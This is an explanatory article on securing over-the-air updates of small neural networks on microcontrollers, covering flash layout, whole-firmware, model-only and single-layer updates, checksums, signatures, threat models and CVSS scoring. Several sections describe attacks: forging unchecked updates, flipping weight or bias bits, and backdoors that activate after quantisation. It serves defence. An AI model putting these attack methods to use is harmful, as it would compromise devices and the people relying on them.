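# Securing over-the-air model updates on microcontrollers, from whole firmware images to single layers

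## How a model is stored and updated on a microcontroller

A microcontroller is a single chip that holds a processor, a little memory and the circuits that connect it to sensors, motors and radios. Since the late 2010s, engineers have been running small neural networks on these chips, a practice called TinyML. The network classifies sensor readings on the device, so the device only has to send out the result. Networks go out of date, for example when a factory changes its machines or a developer finds a fault in the model. Often nobody can reach the device with a cable, so the replacement is sent by radio as an over-the-air update.

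An over-the-air update can replace everything the chip runs, only the neural network (a model-only update), or just one or a few of the network's layers (a single-layer update). Smaller updates leave less to send and store, but their effect on security is harder to work out. A device that accepts its model in pieces may have more ways to end up with a model that someone has tampered with, that is out of date, or whose parts were never tested together. Much depends on where the model sits on the chip, what code reads it and how much space is left.

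### The devices

Keyword spotting is the standard example. A microphone runs all the time, and a small network checks the sound for a handful of words. In the version used in *MicroNets* (Banbury, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), the network assigns one second of audio to one of twelve classes: ten words, silence, or any other word.

Networks on microcontrollers are also commonly used to monitor machinery, using vibration or sound from sensors to flag a machine that has begun to run abnormally. Banbury and colleagues trained networks to identify which of four machines made a sound, using only recordings of the machines running normally. They then treated low confidence on a new recording as a sign of a fault. Running the network on the chip saves power because sending data tends to use most of such a device's energy, as Banbury explains in *Neural network architectures for deploying TinyML applications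 on commodity microcontrollers* (2021).

The table lists the resources available on these chips. *Ariel-ML* (Huang, Schleiser and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the first three boards, and *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2022) is the source for the other two.

| Board | Processor clock | Flash | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic nRF52840 DK | 64 MHz | 1 MB | 256 KB |
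| Raspberry Pi Pico 1 | 133 MHz, two cores | 2 MB | 264 KB |
| Raspberry Pi Pico 2 | 150 MHz, two cores | 4 MB | 520 KB |
| Nucleo-64 STM32L476RG | 80 MHz | 1 MB | 128 KB |
| Nucleo-144 STM32F746ZG | 216 MHz | 1 MB | 320 KB |

An iPhone 11 has 4 GB of working memory, more than ten thousand times as much as the last board. Newer microcontrollers mostly add processor cores. Huang and colleagues note that memory budgets have not fundamentally changed, because memory costs money and uses energy.

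### Flash, RAM and the program that runs first

Flash keeps its contents when the power goes off. It holds the program and constant data, which normally includes the neural network's weights. RAM holds the values that change while the program runs, and it loses them at every power cut. Banbury and colleagues measured a speed-up of only about 1% from moving the weights into RAM. The weights then take up space that the network needs for its intermediate results, which cannot go in flash.

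Software can read flash a byte at a time but can erase it only in blocks, called pages. *Over-the-Air (OTA) Updates in Embedded Microcontroller Applications*, a design guide from the chip maker Analog Devices, uses a 2 kB page as its example. To change a few bytes, the software copies the page that holds them to RAM, changes them there, erases the page in flash and writes the whole page back. Each erase wears the flash slightly, and if power fails after the erase starts and before the write finishes, the page's contents are lost.

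When the chip starts, it first runs a small program called the bootloader. A simple bootloader looks up where the current application begins in flash and jumps there, while a more careful one checks the application first. Analog Devices recommends adding a bootloader at a fixed place in flash (address 0), because some designs without one have to move a table that the chip needs to start, and a power cut during that move could permanently break the device. The bootloader can also download and check updates, so each application doesn't need its own copy of that code, but the bootloader itself may then need an update.

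### One image for everything

The rest of the software is usually built into a single binary file, the firmware image, which contains the application, the drivers, perhaps a small operating system and, very often, the model. To build it, a compiler turns the source code into machine code, and a linker joins the pieces and gives every function and table of numbers an address in flash.

A phone's operating system loads each program from a separate file, so one program can be replaced without touching the others. Many microcontrollers have no operating system of that kind. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks and defences, gives this as the reason developers find it hard to update these devices in pieces and rewrite the entire image instead. Ariel-ML, the 2026 toolkit behind the first three rows of the table, still compiles the model, application,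 runtime and operating system into one image.

With this arrangement, correcting a single weight means building a new image. If the model grows by a few kilobytes, whatever the linker placed after it may move, and instructions that refer to the old addresses must then change. A single image has a safety advantage because the developer can test the exact combination that will run, and one version number describes all of it. Toolkits such as RIOT-ML, which builds on the operating system RIOT, can replace the model or even one layer separately, but they give up some of that simplicity.

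### A file to interpret, or code to run

How easily a developer can separate the model from the firmware image depends on the model's form. One common form is a data file, which TensorFlow Lite Micro, an open-source project from Google, uses. OpenMV's *TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers*, part of the documentation for a line of small programmable cameras, describes the file as a list of operators with their weights and array shapes. A program called the interpreter goes through the list in order and, for each operator, calls a matching routine in the firmware to produce the next intermediate result.

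Updating only the model means writing a new file to flash and restarting the interpreter. This works only if the firmware already contains a routine for every operator in the new file and the new model fits in RAM. TensorFlow Lite Micro keeps intermediate results in a fixed-size buffer, the arena, where results can share space if the network never needs them at the same time. *TinySeg* (2024) explains that if a model's peak demand exceeds the arena, the interpreter returns an out-of-memory error at loading and the model cannot run. So even a genuine, undamaged update can leave the device without a working model. OpenMV's cameras avoid the fixed size by first building a temporary interpreter to measure how much memory the model needs, which works as long as enough RAM is available.

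Many developers compile the model into the firmware, so although it is still data, they can't replace it without replacing the whole image. Rajapakse, Karunanayake and Ahmed (2022) report in *Intelligence at the Extreme Edge* that the usual last step in preparing a model is to convert its file into a C array. The build then compiles that array into the firmware with everything else.

The other common form is code. A compiler such as TVM, through its microcontroller version microTVM, reads the trained network and generates C code for it. *U-TOE* (2023), a toolkit for testing models on small boards, compiles that code together with RIOT and writes the result to the chip. The weights become constant arrays, and the list of operators becomes ordinary function calls. Banbury and colleagues write that generated code typically performs best but does not carry over from one type of chip to another.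 If only the weights have changed, a developer could overwrite the arrays, provided they are at known addresses. Any change to the network's structure requires new machine code, which can do whatever the processor can do. This gives an attacker more freedom than a data file, which can only combine routines already in the firmware unless the interpreter has an exploitable bug.

The interpreter adds fairly little overhead. It took 37 KB of flash and 4 KB of RAM in the *MicroNets* measurements. Zhang and colleagues built the same small speech model in several ways on the 80 MHz board from the table. With only optimised C routines, the binary was 28 KB and one run took 46.2 milliseconds. Adding an operating system, Mbed OS, increased the binary by 55 KB, to 83 KB. Adding the interpreter as well increased it by another 16 KB, to 99 KB, and one run then took 48.9 milliseconds.

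Some tools fall between the two forms. The compiler in Ariel-ML packs the weights, machine code for each operator and a short program that sets the order of the operators into one module, which a small runtime then executes. On the Nordic board, one run of an image-recognition network took 982 milliseconds, compared with 1,682 with microTVM, but Ariel-ML used more flash and RAM.

### Layers, weights and quantisation

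A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies an array of input numbers by weights set during training, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer.

A model's layers can differ greatly in size. In the largest keyword-spotting model of *MicroNets*, the last layer turns 248 numbers into scores for the 12 classes, so it has 248 × 12 = 2,976 weights, or about 3 KB at one byte each. One layer in the middle has 276 × 276 = 76,176 weights, or about 76 KB. The whole model takes 612 KB, so an update to only the last layer could, in principle, be about 1/200 the size of the model.

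One byte per weight is the result of quantisation. Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which take four bytes each. Quantisation stores whole numbers instead, usually of 8 bits, along with two values that tie them to the real ones:

real value = scale × (integer − zero point)

The scale is the size of one step, and the zero point is the integer that stands for zero. With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 10, the integer 60 stands for 0.02 × (60 − 10) = 1.0, and the full range of an 8-bit integer, from −128 to 127, covers real values from −2.76 to 2.34. Values between steps are rounded to the nearest step, and values outside the range are set to the nearest limit.

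The saving is up to a factor of four. A 4-bit version of the same keyword model would save more, needing an estimated 375 KB, and its accuracy drops only from 96.5% to 96.3%.

The scale and zero point are as much a part of the model as the weights. With a zero point of 10, a layer that uses the wrong scale of 0.03 reads the integer 60 as 1.5. The chip reports no error, and the layer computes with the wrong number. A replacement layer must therefore use the same scale and zero point as its neighbours for the integers passed between them.

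### Why a second copy may not fit

The safest way to install an update is to write the new version next to the old one, check it, and only then switch over, but this requires enough storage for both. A survey by Huckelberry and colleagues gives an example where there isn't enough. A keyword-spotting application built on a network called DS-CNN uses 687 KB of flash and 216 KB of RAM on a chip with 1 MB of flash and 320 KB of RAM. About 312 KB of flash remains, which is 375 KB too little for a second full copy. RAM can't hold the copy either, because only about 104 KB is free (the survey prints 102), so the device would have to write the incoming image to flash during the download.

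Huckelberry and colleagues credit these figures to *MicroNets*, but they don't match any row of that paper's results. The largest DS-CNN in the paper compiles to a 579 KB binary, including 490 KB for the model, and uses 201 KB of RAM. The largest keyword-spotting network that the paper introduces compiles to 701 KB, including 612 KB for the model. The most likely source is the paper's diagram of how a keyword-spotting model fills the memory of the STM32F746ZG, a chip with exactly 1 MB of flash and 320 KB of RAM. In their slides for the same work, Banbury, Zhou and colleagues divide the occupied flash into four parts: weights and biases; quantisation parameters and the operator graph; the interpreter; and a remainder. If the 687 KB comes from the diagram, it includes both the model and the code that runs it.

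A working device would probably have less than 312 KB of flash to spare, because the measured binaries leave out much of what a real product contains. For DS-CNN and the MicroNet keyword models, the binary is always 89 KB larger than the model, however large the model, and that 89 KB is the interpreter and its supporting code. Application logic will take more flash, as Banbury and colleagues point out, and so will the radio and update software. Huckelberry and colleagues put the network stack, update code and cryptography of RIOT-ML at about 55 KB.

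The survey's conclusion holds despite the confusion over its source, because two copies of the 579 KB binary would not fit in 1 MB either. But it depends on the model. The medium-sized MicroNet compiles to 252 KB, so two copies take up about half the flash, and its accuracy is 95.8%, compared with 96.5% for the large one. Developers who want the large model can use a chip with more flash. In the 2020 price list in *MicroNets*, the chip with 1 MB cost $5 and the one with 2 MB cost $8.

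Separating the model from the firmware does not save enough space to fit a second model in 1,024 KB of flash, because the 579 KB binary and a second 490 KB model need 1,069 KB. A spare copy of one 76 KB layer fits easily.

### What a device can check

A device that receives new software by radio has to decide whether to accept it. The simplest check is a checksum, a short number that the sender computes from the data with a public formula and attaches to it. The device repeats the calculation and compares the results. If interference flipped a bit in transit, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But the formula uses no secret, so an attacker who alters the model can attach a new checksum that matches, and the device will detect nothing wrong. Huckelberry and colleagues found that an update system called Minerva relies on checksums alone.

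A digest is also a short value that anyone can compute, but it comes from a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same result. A device that already has the correct digest from a trusted source can therefore recognise the correct file. A digest that arrives alongside the file can reveal accidental corruption but not tampering, because an attacker can change the file and recompute the digest. The guide from Analog Devices overstates this protection when it claims that the device will notice any change to the message or the digest.

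A message authentication code is calculated with a secret key, so only someone with the key can produce the right value. The device needs the same key to check the code, so anyone who extracts it from one device can forge updates for every device that shares it. It also matters whose key is used. LoRaWAN, a long-range radio standard for low-power devices, puts such a code on its messages, which protects the radio link but doesn't show who made the model inside them.

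Digital signatures avoid the shared secret by using a pair of keys. The developer signs the digest with a private key, which is kept secret. The device holds only the public key, which checks signatures, so an attacker who reads that key out still cannot create them. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved exactly these bytes. It does not prove that the model works well or is the latest version, since an old version with a known fault keeps its valid signature. Signatures are also slow to check because most microcontrollers have no hardware for the calculation and must do it in software.

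Encryption hides the contents from anyone without the key, which matters to a company that regards its model as a trade secret. It takes few enough resources to run on these chips, and Huckelberry and colleagues cite a version of the AES cipher with less than 1 KB of code. But encryption doesn't prove where the model came from. With some common ways of using AES, an attacker who flips one bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted data, and can corrupt a weight without reading it. A developer who wants the model to be secret and genuine has to both encrypt and sign it.

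## What an attacker can do through the update channel

The update channel carries new models from the developer to installed devices. Its purpose is to change what a device does, so an attacker who controls it needs no other way in. Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz write in *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things* that a firmware update "is, by definition, remote code execution", meaning that someone far away decides what program the device runs. Their document comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many internet standards. It lists ways to abuse an update and what the manifest, a signed description of the update, must contain to prevent them.

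### Who the attacker may be

An attacker within radio range needs the least access. They can use a receiver to record an unencrypted model as the developer sends it. With a transmitter, they can alter or replace the model if the device doesn't check who made the update. They can also replay an old update that the developer signed (a rollback attack), or jam the signal so that a new one never arrives.

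The radio protocol may hinder an attacker, but Huckelberry and colleagues describe weaknesses in the common ones. Bluetooth Low Energy can encrypt its messages, but across many revisions, flaws in how devices pair have let attackers eavesdrop or place themselves between the two devices. Zigbee encrypts the contents of a message but not the device's address, so an attacker can flood a chosen device with messages until its battery runs down. LoRaWAN 1.1 fixed several known flaws, including vulnerability to replay attacks, but devices running in backward-compatible mode may still have them.

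Signatures and encryption do little against an attacker who blocks updates. Moran and colleagues point out that someone who intercepts a device's traffic can also alter the status reports it sends back. If nothing authenticates those reports, the developer's records could list a device as running the new model when it still runs the old one.

Someone who breaks into the update server can reach every device without physical access to any of them. If the developer signs updates on a separate machine, this attacker can't alter a model without invalidating its signature. They can still copy any unencrypted model on the server, stop sending updates or send old ones. They can also send a genuine update to the wrong product. If both products trust the same key and the signed data don't name the intended target, a device may accept the update and stop working. If the developer publishes layers separately,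 the attacker can combine genuine layers from different releases into a model that nobody has tested.

A break-in is much worse if the server can request signatures. A developer can keep the private key in a hardware security module, which signs data without releasing the key. Moran and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls a server connected to the module can still use it to sign anything.

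A thief who has the signing key can make updates that devices accept as the developer's own. The thief still needs a way to deliver them, and the signing key doesn't decrypt anything, so an encrypted model stays secret. The damage depends on which updates devices accept from that key. A developer could use one key for whole firmware images and another that devices accept only for the model. A thief with the model key could then install a bad model but not new code, provided the model is a data file.

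An attacker with physical access to the device doesn't need the radio. If the manufacturer leaves the microcontroller's programming and debugging ports open, the attacker can copy the flash or write to it. Huckelberry and colleagues cite a study in which researchers extracted firmware from products by Amazon, Google, LG, Samsung and Asus. Closing the ports doesn't always protect the model. Other researchers worked out the number of layers and the weights of networks on two microcontrollers by measuring the chips' electromagnetic emissions. The attacker can also keep the device on an old model by keeping it offline. These attacks normally affect one device, unless it contains a secret that the whole fleet shares.

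Finally, an attacker can corrupt the model before the developer signs it. Moran and colleagues give the example of malware on a developer's computer that inserts code into each new update. A supplier of training data or of a ready-made network could corrupt the model in a similar way. The attacker does not need to intercept or forge an update, because the developer signs and delivers the corrupted model.

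### Minerva: updates with only a checksum

Minerva, the update system from Shishir Patil's 2024 Berkeley thesis, *Systems for Machine Learning on Edge Devices*, relies on checksums alone, according to Huckelberry and colleagues. They say that many other update systems for these devices are equally simple. Their account of Minerva is second-hand, and they describe attacks that such a design would allow but no attack on a working device.

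The easiest attack is to copy the model. According to the Minerva paper, the system sends firmware unencrypted, so anyone who records the transmission gets an exact copy of the model without touching the device. Other methods of theft take more work and often produce a worse copy. For instance, an attacker with access to a device can feed it inputs, record its outputs and train an imitation. In one experiment that Huckelberry and colleagues cite, imitations of two small models reached accuracies of 90% and 69%.

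A competitor could put the copy straight into a product. An attacker could search the firmware for bugs or use the model to find inputs it gets wrong. They could also try to reconstruct some of the training data, which matters if the developer trained the model on medical records or pictures of people.

One reason to leave updates unencrypted is that the usual encryption software is large. Internet services protect their connections with a protocol called TLS. Mbed TLS, a version for small devices, takes between 45 and 300 KB, plus a 16 KB buffer by default. At 300 KB, it would use nearly all of the 312 KB of flash left over in the survey's keyword-spotting example. A developer can avoid this by encrypting the update itself rather than the connection.

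Sending one layer at a time exposes less of the model in each transmission, but an eavesdropper who keeps listening can collect the layers. Encryption doesn't hide an update's size, and because layers differ so much in size, an eavesdropper may be able to infer which one the developer changed. The size reveals much less when the developer always sends the whole model.

Sending a false update is harder than eavesdropping on the channel because the attacker has to know how the system formats its updates, but the checksum doesn't prevent it. A false firmware image can do whatever the hardware allows. Huckelberry and colleagues give the example of an image that sends all the data the device collects to the attacker's server. A keyword spotter could send sound from its microphone rather than just the words it recognised. An attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed could leave the code alone and swap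 in a model that misses one particular word.

If the channel accepted only model files, the attacker could still swap the model but would need to exploit a bug in the interpreter to add code that sends the sound elsewhere. Limiting what an update can replace therefore reduces the harm a forged update can do, although it doesn't make updates harder to forge.

The attacker can also disable the device by sending an image that doesn't work. The radio software is normally part of the image, so the developer may be unable to repair the device remotely, and someone then has to visit it. After a bad model-only update, the rest of the firmware may still run and accept a replacement model.

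### What the severity score measures

Huckelberry and colleagues rate this attack 7.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating security flaws. They assume that the attack is difficult and that the attacker must be on the same local network or in radio range, which CVSS calls adjacent access. The attacker needs no account on the device and no help from its user. The damage stays within the vulnerable system, but the harm to its confidentiality, integrity and availability is high.

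CVSS turns each of these judgements into a number, and NIST's *CVSS v3 Equations*, from the US standards institute, gives the formulas that combine them. The first part measures how easy the attack is:

8.22 × 0.62 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 1.62

After the constant, the factors stand for adjacent access, high difficulty, no account and no help from a user. The second part measures the harm, with 0.56 as the value for "high":

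6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

The sum is 7.49, which the standard rounds up to 7.5. The survey also lists 7.5 for an attacker who intercepts messages without harming availability, but the formula gives 6.8.

An attacker who reaches a whole fleet through its update server doesn't have to be nearby. The *CVSS v3.1 Base Score Calculator* calls this kind of access "network" and describes it as open to attackers up to and including the entire internet. This rating raises the attack vector factor from 0.62 to 0.85, and the score becomes 8.1. If the assessor also decides that a flaw in the server harms the devices as a separate system, the score is 9.0. Once an attacker controls the server, sending a false update to devices that check only a checksum is arguably easy. Rating the difficulty that way raises the score more, to 9.8, even without counting the devices as separate.

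An attack that can reach every device the company has sold scores 8.1, only slightly more than the 7.5 for an attack limited to the devices in one building. The formula has no term for the number of devices or the likelihood of an attack. What the device does also has little effect on the score, so a hospital's patient monitor gets the same 7.5 as a talking toy with the same flaw. The monitor's owner can mark confidentiality, integrity or availability as especially important, but the score stays at 7.5 because the formula caps the term in square brackets at 0.915, and here it is already 0.9148.

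CVSS 4.0 adds separate ratings for some of what is missing. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, which maintains the standard, lists safety, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and how well the system recovers. These ratings don't change the score. The scores are also less precise than their decimals suggest, because the formula approximates expert opinion. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* found that scores differ by 0.13 points on average, and by at most 0.40, from the nearest scoring system that fully matches that opinion.

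### How small a harmful change can be

An attacker can change a model's answers by editing a small part of it. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) edited a small built-in iOS model that chooses between grouping events and showing the most recent. After they changed four weights (16 bytes) in its weight file, the model switched its answer with complete confidence on seven of eight test inputs and gave the two answers equal probability on the eighth. A 64-byte change to another model reversed its answer on every test input. The researchers found no check on the weights when the system loaded either model.

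Agyemang and colleagues needed extensive access to do this. They used a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1 that had been jailbroken, which removed Apple's restrictions on changing the system. On an ordinary iPhone, these files are on a sealed, read-only part of the storage, and even an attacker with full administrator rights could not edit them. Restarting the test device restored the original behaviour. The researchers assumed that Apple's update channel was secure and did not attack it. They also ran the models directly and did not show that an iOS feature acted on a wrong answer.

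An iPhone is far more powerful than a microcontroller, and the 16 edited bytes were nearly 8% of a 208-byte weight file, so the result doesn't show that 16 bytes would be enough to control a 612 KB keyword model. The lack of later checks is more relevant to microcontrollers. iOS verifies the sealed storage when it starts, but the researchers found nothing that checked the individual model files afterwards. A microcontroller that checks an update only on arrival has a similar gap, which anyone who can later write to its flash could use. Agyemang and colleagues say that checking each file's hash when it loaded would have caught every harmful edit they made.

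An attacker can damage some networks by changing only a few bits. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped single bits in quantised networks and found that the loss of accuracy depended heavily on where the bit was. One flipped bit moves an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps of its scale. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, give the example of a weight that changes from 85 to −43. Biases usually have 32 bits, because the network adds them to sums that are too large for 8. Flipping one of the highest bits of a bias can move it by a billion steps. These steps are usually smaller than a weight's, but the change can still be much larger than everything else in the sum.

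In ResNet18, an image-recognition network, flipping one random bit among the high-precision values lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with zero for the 8-bit values. Abumandour and colleagues also tested a DS-CNN with about 22,600 parameters that recognised spoken words with 92.0% accuracy. For this network and three image networks, successful attacks took a median of two to four flips to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. The attacker picked bits at random from the high-precision values and didn't need to know any of the weights.

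These figures assume that every chosen bit flips. That is optimistic for Rowhammer, the technique the study tested on a server, which disturbs main memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Rowhammer also doesn't work on flash, where microcontrollers usually keep their weights. But an attacker who can alter an unauthenticated update can change any bit they choose, so the assumption holds for them.

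Some quantised networks are more robust. Zhang, Huang and colleagues built a tool that can prove no bit-flip attack of a given size will change a network's answer for a given range of inputs, and it succeeded for most of the normal networks they tested. By default, the tool assumes that the attacker alters only one weight or bias, but someone who can rewrite an update can alter any number of them. The networks they tested also store biases at the same low precision as weights, so they don't have the 32-bit values that proved so fragile in the other study.

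A single-layer update needs checks as strict as those for a whole model. The last layer of the large keyword model has 12 outputs. If it has one 32-bit bias for each, the biases take up 48 bytes, and an attacker who changes only those could make the model give the same answer to every sound.

### Backdoors planted before signing

A ruined model soon attracts attention because it gets ordinary inputs wrong. A model with a backdoor works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular sound, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data. Huckelberry and colleagues describe a method that needed only about 50 altered examples and worked more than 90% of the time. Developers of small models often start from a network that someone else has trained, so an attacker could also supply one that already contains a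 backdoor.

Signing doesn't stop a backdoor that is already in the model when the developer calculates the digest, because the signature will be valid. Encryption doesn't stop it either, and it makes the model harder for outsiders to inspect.

The developer may also miss the backdoor in testing, especially if it appears only after quantisation. In that case, the trigger does nothing in the original network, so the network can pass a search for backdoors. The backdoor becomes active when the developer converts the weights to small integers. With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 0, for example, the nearly equal weights 0.0299 and 0.0301 become 0.02 and 0.04. Because this rounding is predictable, an attacker can make such shifts across thousands of weights add up to a backdoor.

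How well this would work in practice is less clear. The first attack of this kind required the attacker to know the exact quantisation method in advance, which Huckelberry and colleagues call a strong assumption. Later researchers studied what happens when the developer uses a different method, but the survey still lists this as an open question for small devices. The method may be easier to guess on these devices, because so many developers use 8-bit integers and the same few tools.

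The developer should at least test the quantised model, since that is the one the devices will run. But an ordinary accuracy test probably won't contain the trigger, and the survey reports that methods for finding backdoors in full-precision networks don't work on quantised ones. Researchers have proposed defences for the conversion step. One rounds some weights away from the nearest integer, which disrupts the attacker's predictions about rounding. Another adjusts the quantised network until the activations in each layer match those of the original. The developer can apply both before release, so neither uses memory or power on the device.

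The survey rates backdoors at only 4.2 because it assumes the attacker has physical access and counts only the harm to integrity. Assuming network access instead raises the score to 5.9. That still seems low for an attack in which the developer's own update system delivers a validly signed backdoor to every device.

### Which property stops which threat

Most of the pairings in the table follow Moran and colleagues' requirements. These requirements exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the device, so the table draws on Huckelberry and colleagues for such attacks.

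| Threat | Property that stops it |
|---|---|
| Someone records the model in transit | Confidentiality: only the intended devices can decrypt the update |
| Someone alters an update or sends a false one | Authenticity: the device accepts only updates with a valid signature or authentication code |
| Someone replays an old, genuine update | Freshness: the device rejects versions older than the one it has |
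| Someone sends a genuine update for another product | Compatibility: the signed data name the vendor and type of device |
| Someone combines genuine layers from different releases | Consistency: the signed data name the exact set of layers that belong together |
| Someone blocks an update | No property of the update stops this, but authenticated status reports help the developer notice |
| Someone changes the model after the device has checked it | Repeated verification: the device checks the model again each time it starts |
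| Someone steals or misuses the signing key | Key protection, and a way to replace the key on every device |
| Someone corrupts the model before signing | No property of the update stops this, so the developer needs a secure build system and tests of the final, quantised model |
| Someone holding the device reads or rewrites its flash | Hardware protection: locked debugging connections, and a check at start-up that relies on a key fixed in the chip |

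## Choosing how much of the device to replace

A developer can replace the whole firmware, only the model, or single layers. This choice determines how much radio time and flash the update needs, and how much an attacker could replace with a forged one. In each case, a delta update can shorten what the developer sends by listing only the differences from a version already on the device.

| Update | What the developer sends | Where the device writes it | How running code finds it | Restart | Typical failure |
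|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole firmware | One image containing the program and model | A spare slot, or over the old image | The bootloader jumps to it | The whole device | The new image starts but can't receive another update |
| Model only | A model file | A model slot, a file system or RAM | The program opens the file or follows a stored address | Only the interpreter | The firmware lacks an operator or enough memory |
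| Single layer | Weights, biases and sometimes scales | Over the old layer, or in a spare area | A fixed address or a table of addresses | Often none, but the model must pause | The layer doesn't match its neighbours |
| Delta | Instructions for copying and changing old bytes | Usually a spare slot, where the device rebuilds the full version | As for the full version | As for the full version | The device starts from the wrong base |

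### Replacing the whole firmware

Most microcontroller updates still replace the whole firmware image, according to *Microcontroller Software Continuous Deployment* (2025), which proposes separately updatable code modules for RIOT.

Fitschen (2021) explains in *Secure Update of IoT Devices over Low Data Rate Wireless Networks* that RIOT's own bootloader works with two firmware slots. The running firmware downloads the new image into the unused slot, then restarts the device. An image built for one slot normally won't run in the other because machine code contains addresses. RIOT therefore builds each release twice, once for each slot, and the device has to fetch the right build.

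Other designs always run the firmware from the same place and copy the new image there after checking it. *Incremental firmware update over-the-air for low-power IoT devices over LoRaWAN* (De Simone, Turvani and Riente, 2025) describes a beehive monitor that works this way. Two full copies of its firmware, at about 137 KB each, don't fit in the microcontroller's 256 KB of flash, but the device also has a separate 1 MB flash chip.

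An attacker who installs a forged firmware image can also replace the code that checks the next update, and so block the developer's repairs.

### Replacing only the model

To switch models in TensorFlow Lite Micro, the program stores the new model file and restarts the interpreter with the file's address. The radio connection and the rest of the application can keep running.

*OTA-TinyML* (Sudharsan, Breslin and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind. A device downloads a model from a web server over an encrypted HTTPS connection and stores the file in flash, on a separate memory chip or on an SD card. When the application needs the model, the device copies the file into RAM and starts the interpreter. The researchers found that the interpreter works identically whether the model comes from a file or from an array compiled into the firmware.

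The tests covered 16 models on seven boards, from an Adafruit Feather M4 with 192 KB of RAM to an Arduino Portenta with 8 MB. Two boards with SD cards downloaded all 16 models. The Feather could run only the two smallest, an 18 KB speech model and a 19 KB gesture model. The largest, a 22.6 MB speech recogniser, was too big for the RAM of any board, so even the boards that downloaded it could not use it. The tests checked whether the boards could download, store and run the models, but did not measure time, energy or recovery from a failed download.

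Copying the whole model into RAM can use most of a microcontroller's memory. A generic ESP32 board has 520 KB of RAM, and the largest keyword model in the test would take 492 KB of it, not counting the interpreter's intermediate results. If the file is in the chip's built-in flash, the interpreter can usually read the weights from there without copying them into RAM. An SD card doesn't allow this because the processor can't address its contents directly.

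The server can supply a model as a binary file or as the text of a C array. The text is about six times larger because each byte becomes several characters, so the 18 KB speech model grows to 112 KB. In the paper's closing example, a $3 ESP32 with 4 MB of flash fetches models of 3, 2.7 and 3.2 MB. Those are the text sizes, and the flash couldn't hold all three at once. As binary files, the largest versions of the same models need about 1.5 MB in total.

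HTTPS protects the download from eavesdropping and tampering in transit, provided the device checks the server's certificate. It doesn't protect against an attacker who breaks into the server or swaps the SD card. Sudharsan and colleagues recommend that manufacturers sign updates and that devices refuse old versions, but their own system checks neither signatures nor versions, and they leave such additions to future work.

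Golioth's *How to Update a TensorFlow Lite Model Remotely* describes replacing a model without new firmware, using the company's commercial service for managing connected devices. In the example, an M5Stack CoreS3 board recognises the words "yes" and "no", and a new model adds "stop" and "go". The developer uploads the new model with its own name and version number, then releases it. The device receives a notice, downloads the file in blocks and saves it to an SD card.

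Most of the developer's work is in switching to the new model. Golioth started from a speech example that had the settings for its one model hard-coded in the program. It moved them into a header at the start of the model file, so that each model file contains its own settings. Otherwise, an authentic new model could run with the old model's settings and give wrong answers.

Golioth's published code shows less about security. It includes the whole function that saves each block, which has no digest or signature check. The surrounding functions are printed without some of their error handling, so the complete example may check the file elsewhere. The printed code also opens the file for appending, so if a download stops halfway and starts again under the same version number, the new data will follow the partial copy unless the program deletes that copy first. A developer who adapts this code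 should verify the finished file before loading it, and again after a restart, because anyone with the device can remove the card.

Other companies offer similar updates. Edge Impulse, which sells tools for building small models, has a tutorial on sending only a model's weights to a microcontroller. Analog Devices developed model updates for swarms of small robots that often move out of range of a central network. The code for that project, OpenSwarm's *ota-cnn*, includes one script that converts a PyTorch network into a binary file and another that uploads the file to the robot's MAX78000 chip.

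### Replacing single layers, and RIOT-ML

If a layer's weights have a fixed address in flash, the device can overwrite them and change nothing else. The model must not run until the new weights are written. On most chips, erased flash reads as all ones, which is −1 as an 8-bit signed integer, so the network would briefly have a layer whose weights are all −1. If power failed at that point, the layer would stay that way.

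A safer method is to keep a table with the address of each layer. The device writes the new layer to a spare area, checks it and then changes one entry in the table. This uses a little more flash and makes the table a possible target for attackers, since an altered address could make the network read the wrong layer, or any other data on the chip, as weights.

*RIOT-ML* (Huang, Zandberg and colleagues, 2024) is the main published toolkit that can update single layers. It combines the RIOT operating system, a model compiler, performance measurement tools, secure over-the-air updates, and access to a shared collection of test boards. It succeeds *U-TOE*, a testing toolkit from some of the same researchers.

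Both toolkits use microTVM to compile networks from PyTorch, TensorFlow and other frameworks, but RIOT-ML adds an update path. RIOT already had one for firmware, based on SUIT, the Internet Engineering Task Force's work on updates for small devices. According to *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices* (2021), the developer puts the update and its signed manifest in an online repository. The device fetches both and installs the update, or discards it if the checks fail. A diagram from the Eclipse Foundation (2023) shows this path on a device with 32 KB of RAM and 256 KB of flash, using internet protocols designed for low-power radios.

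RIOT-ML lets a developer update the whole firmware, the model or one layer through the same path. Huckelberry and colleagues call this finer control one of its major contributions. In their summary, they don't specify whether a layer update can replace machine code as well as weights. This matters for security because machine code gives an attacker much more freedom than weights do.

The compiler also limits what a developer can replace later. To save time and memory, microTVM often merges several operations into one function, or adds steps that convert between number formats. As a result, the compiled pieces may not match the layers the developer sees in PyTorch. *U-TOE* labels each compiled operation with its weights and biases so that a developer can trace it back to the original layer. An update system needs the same information, or it could replace part of a merged operation and leave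 the rest unchanged.

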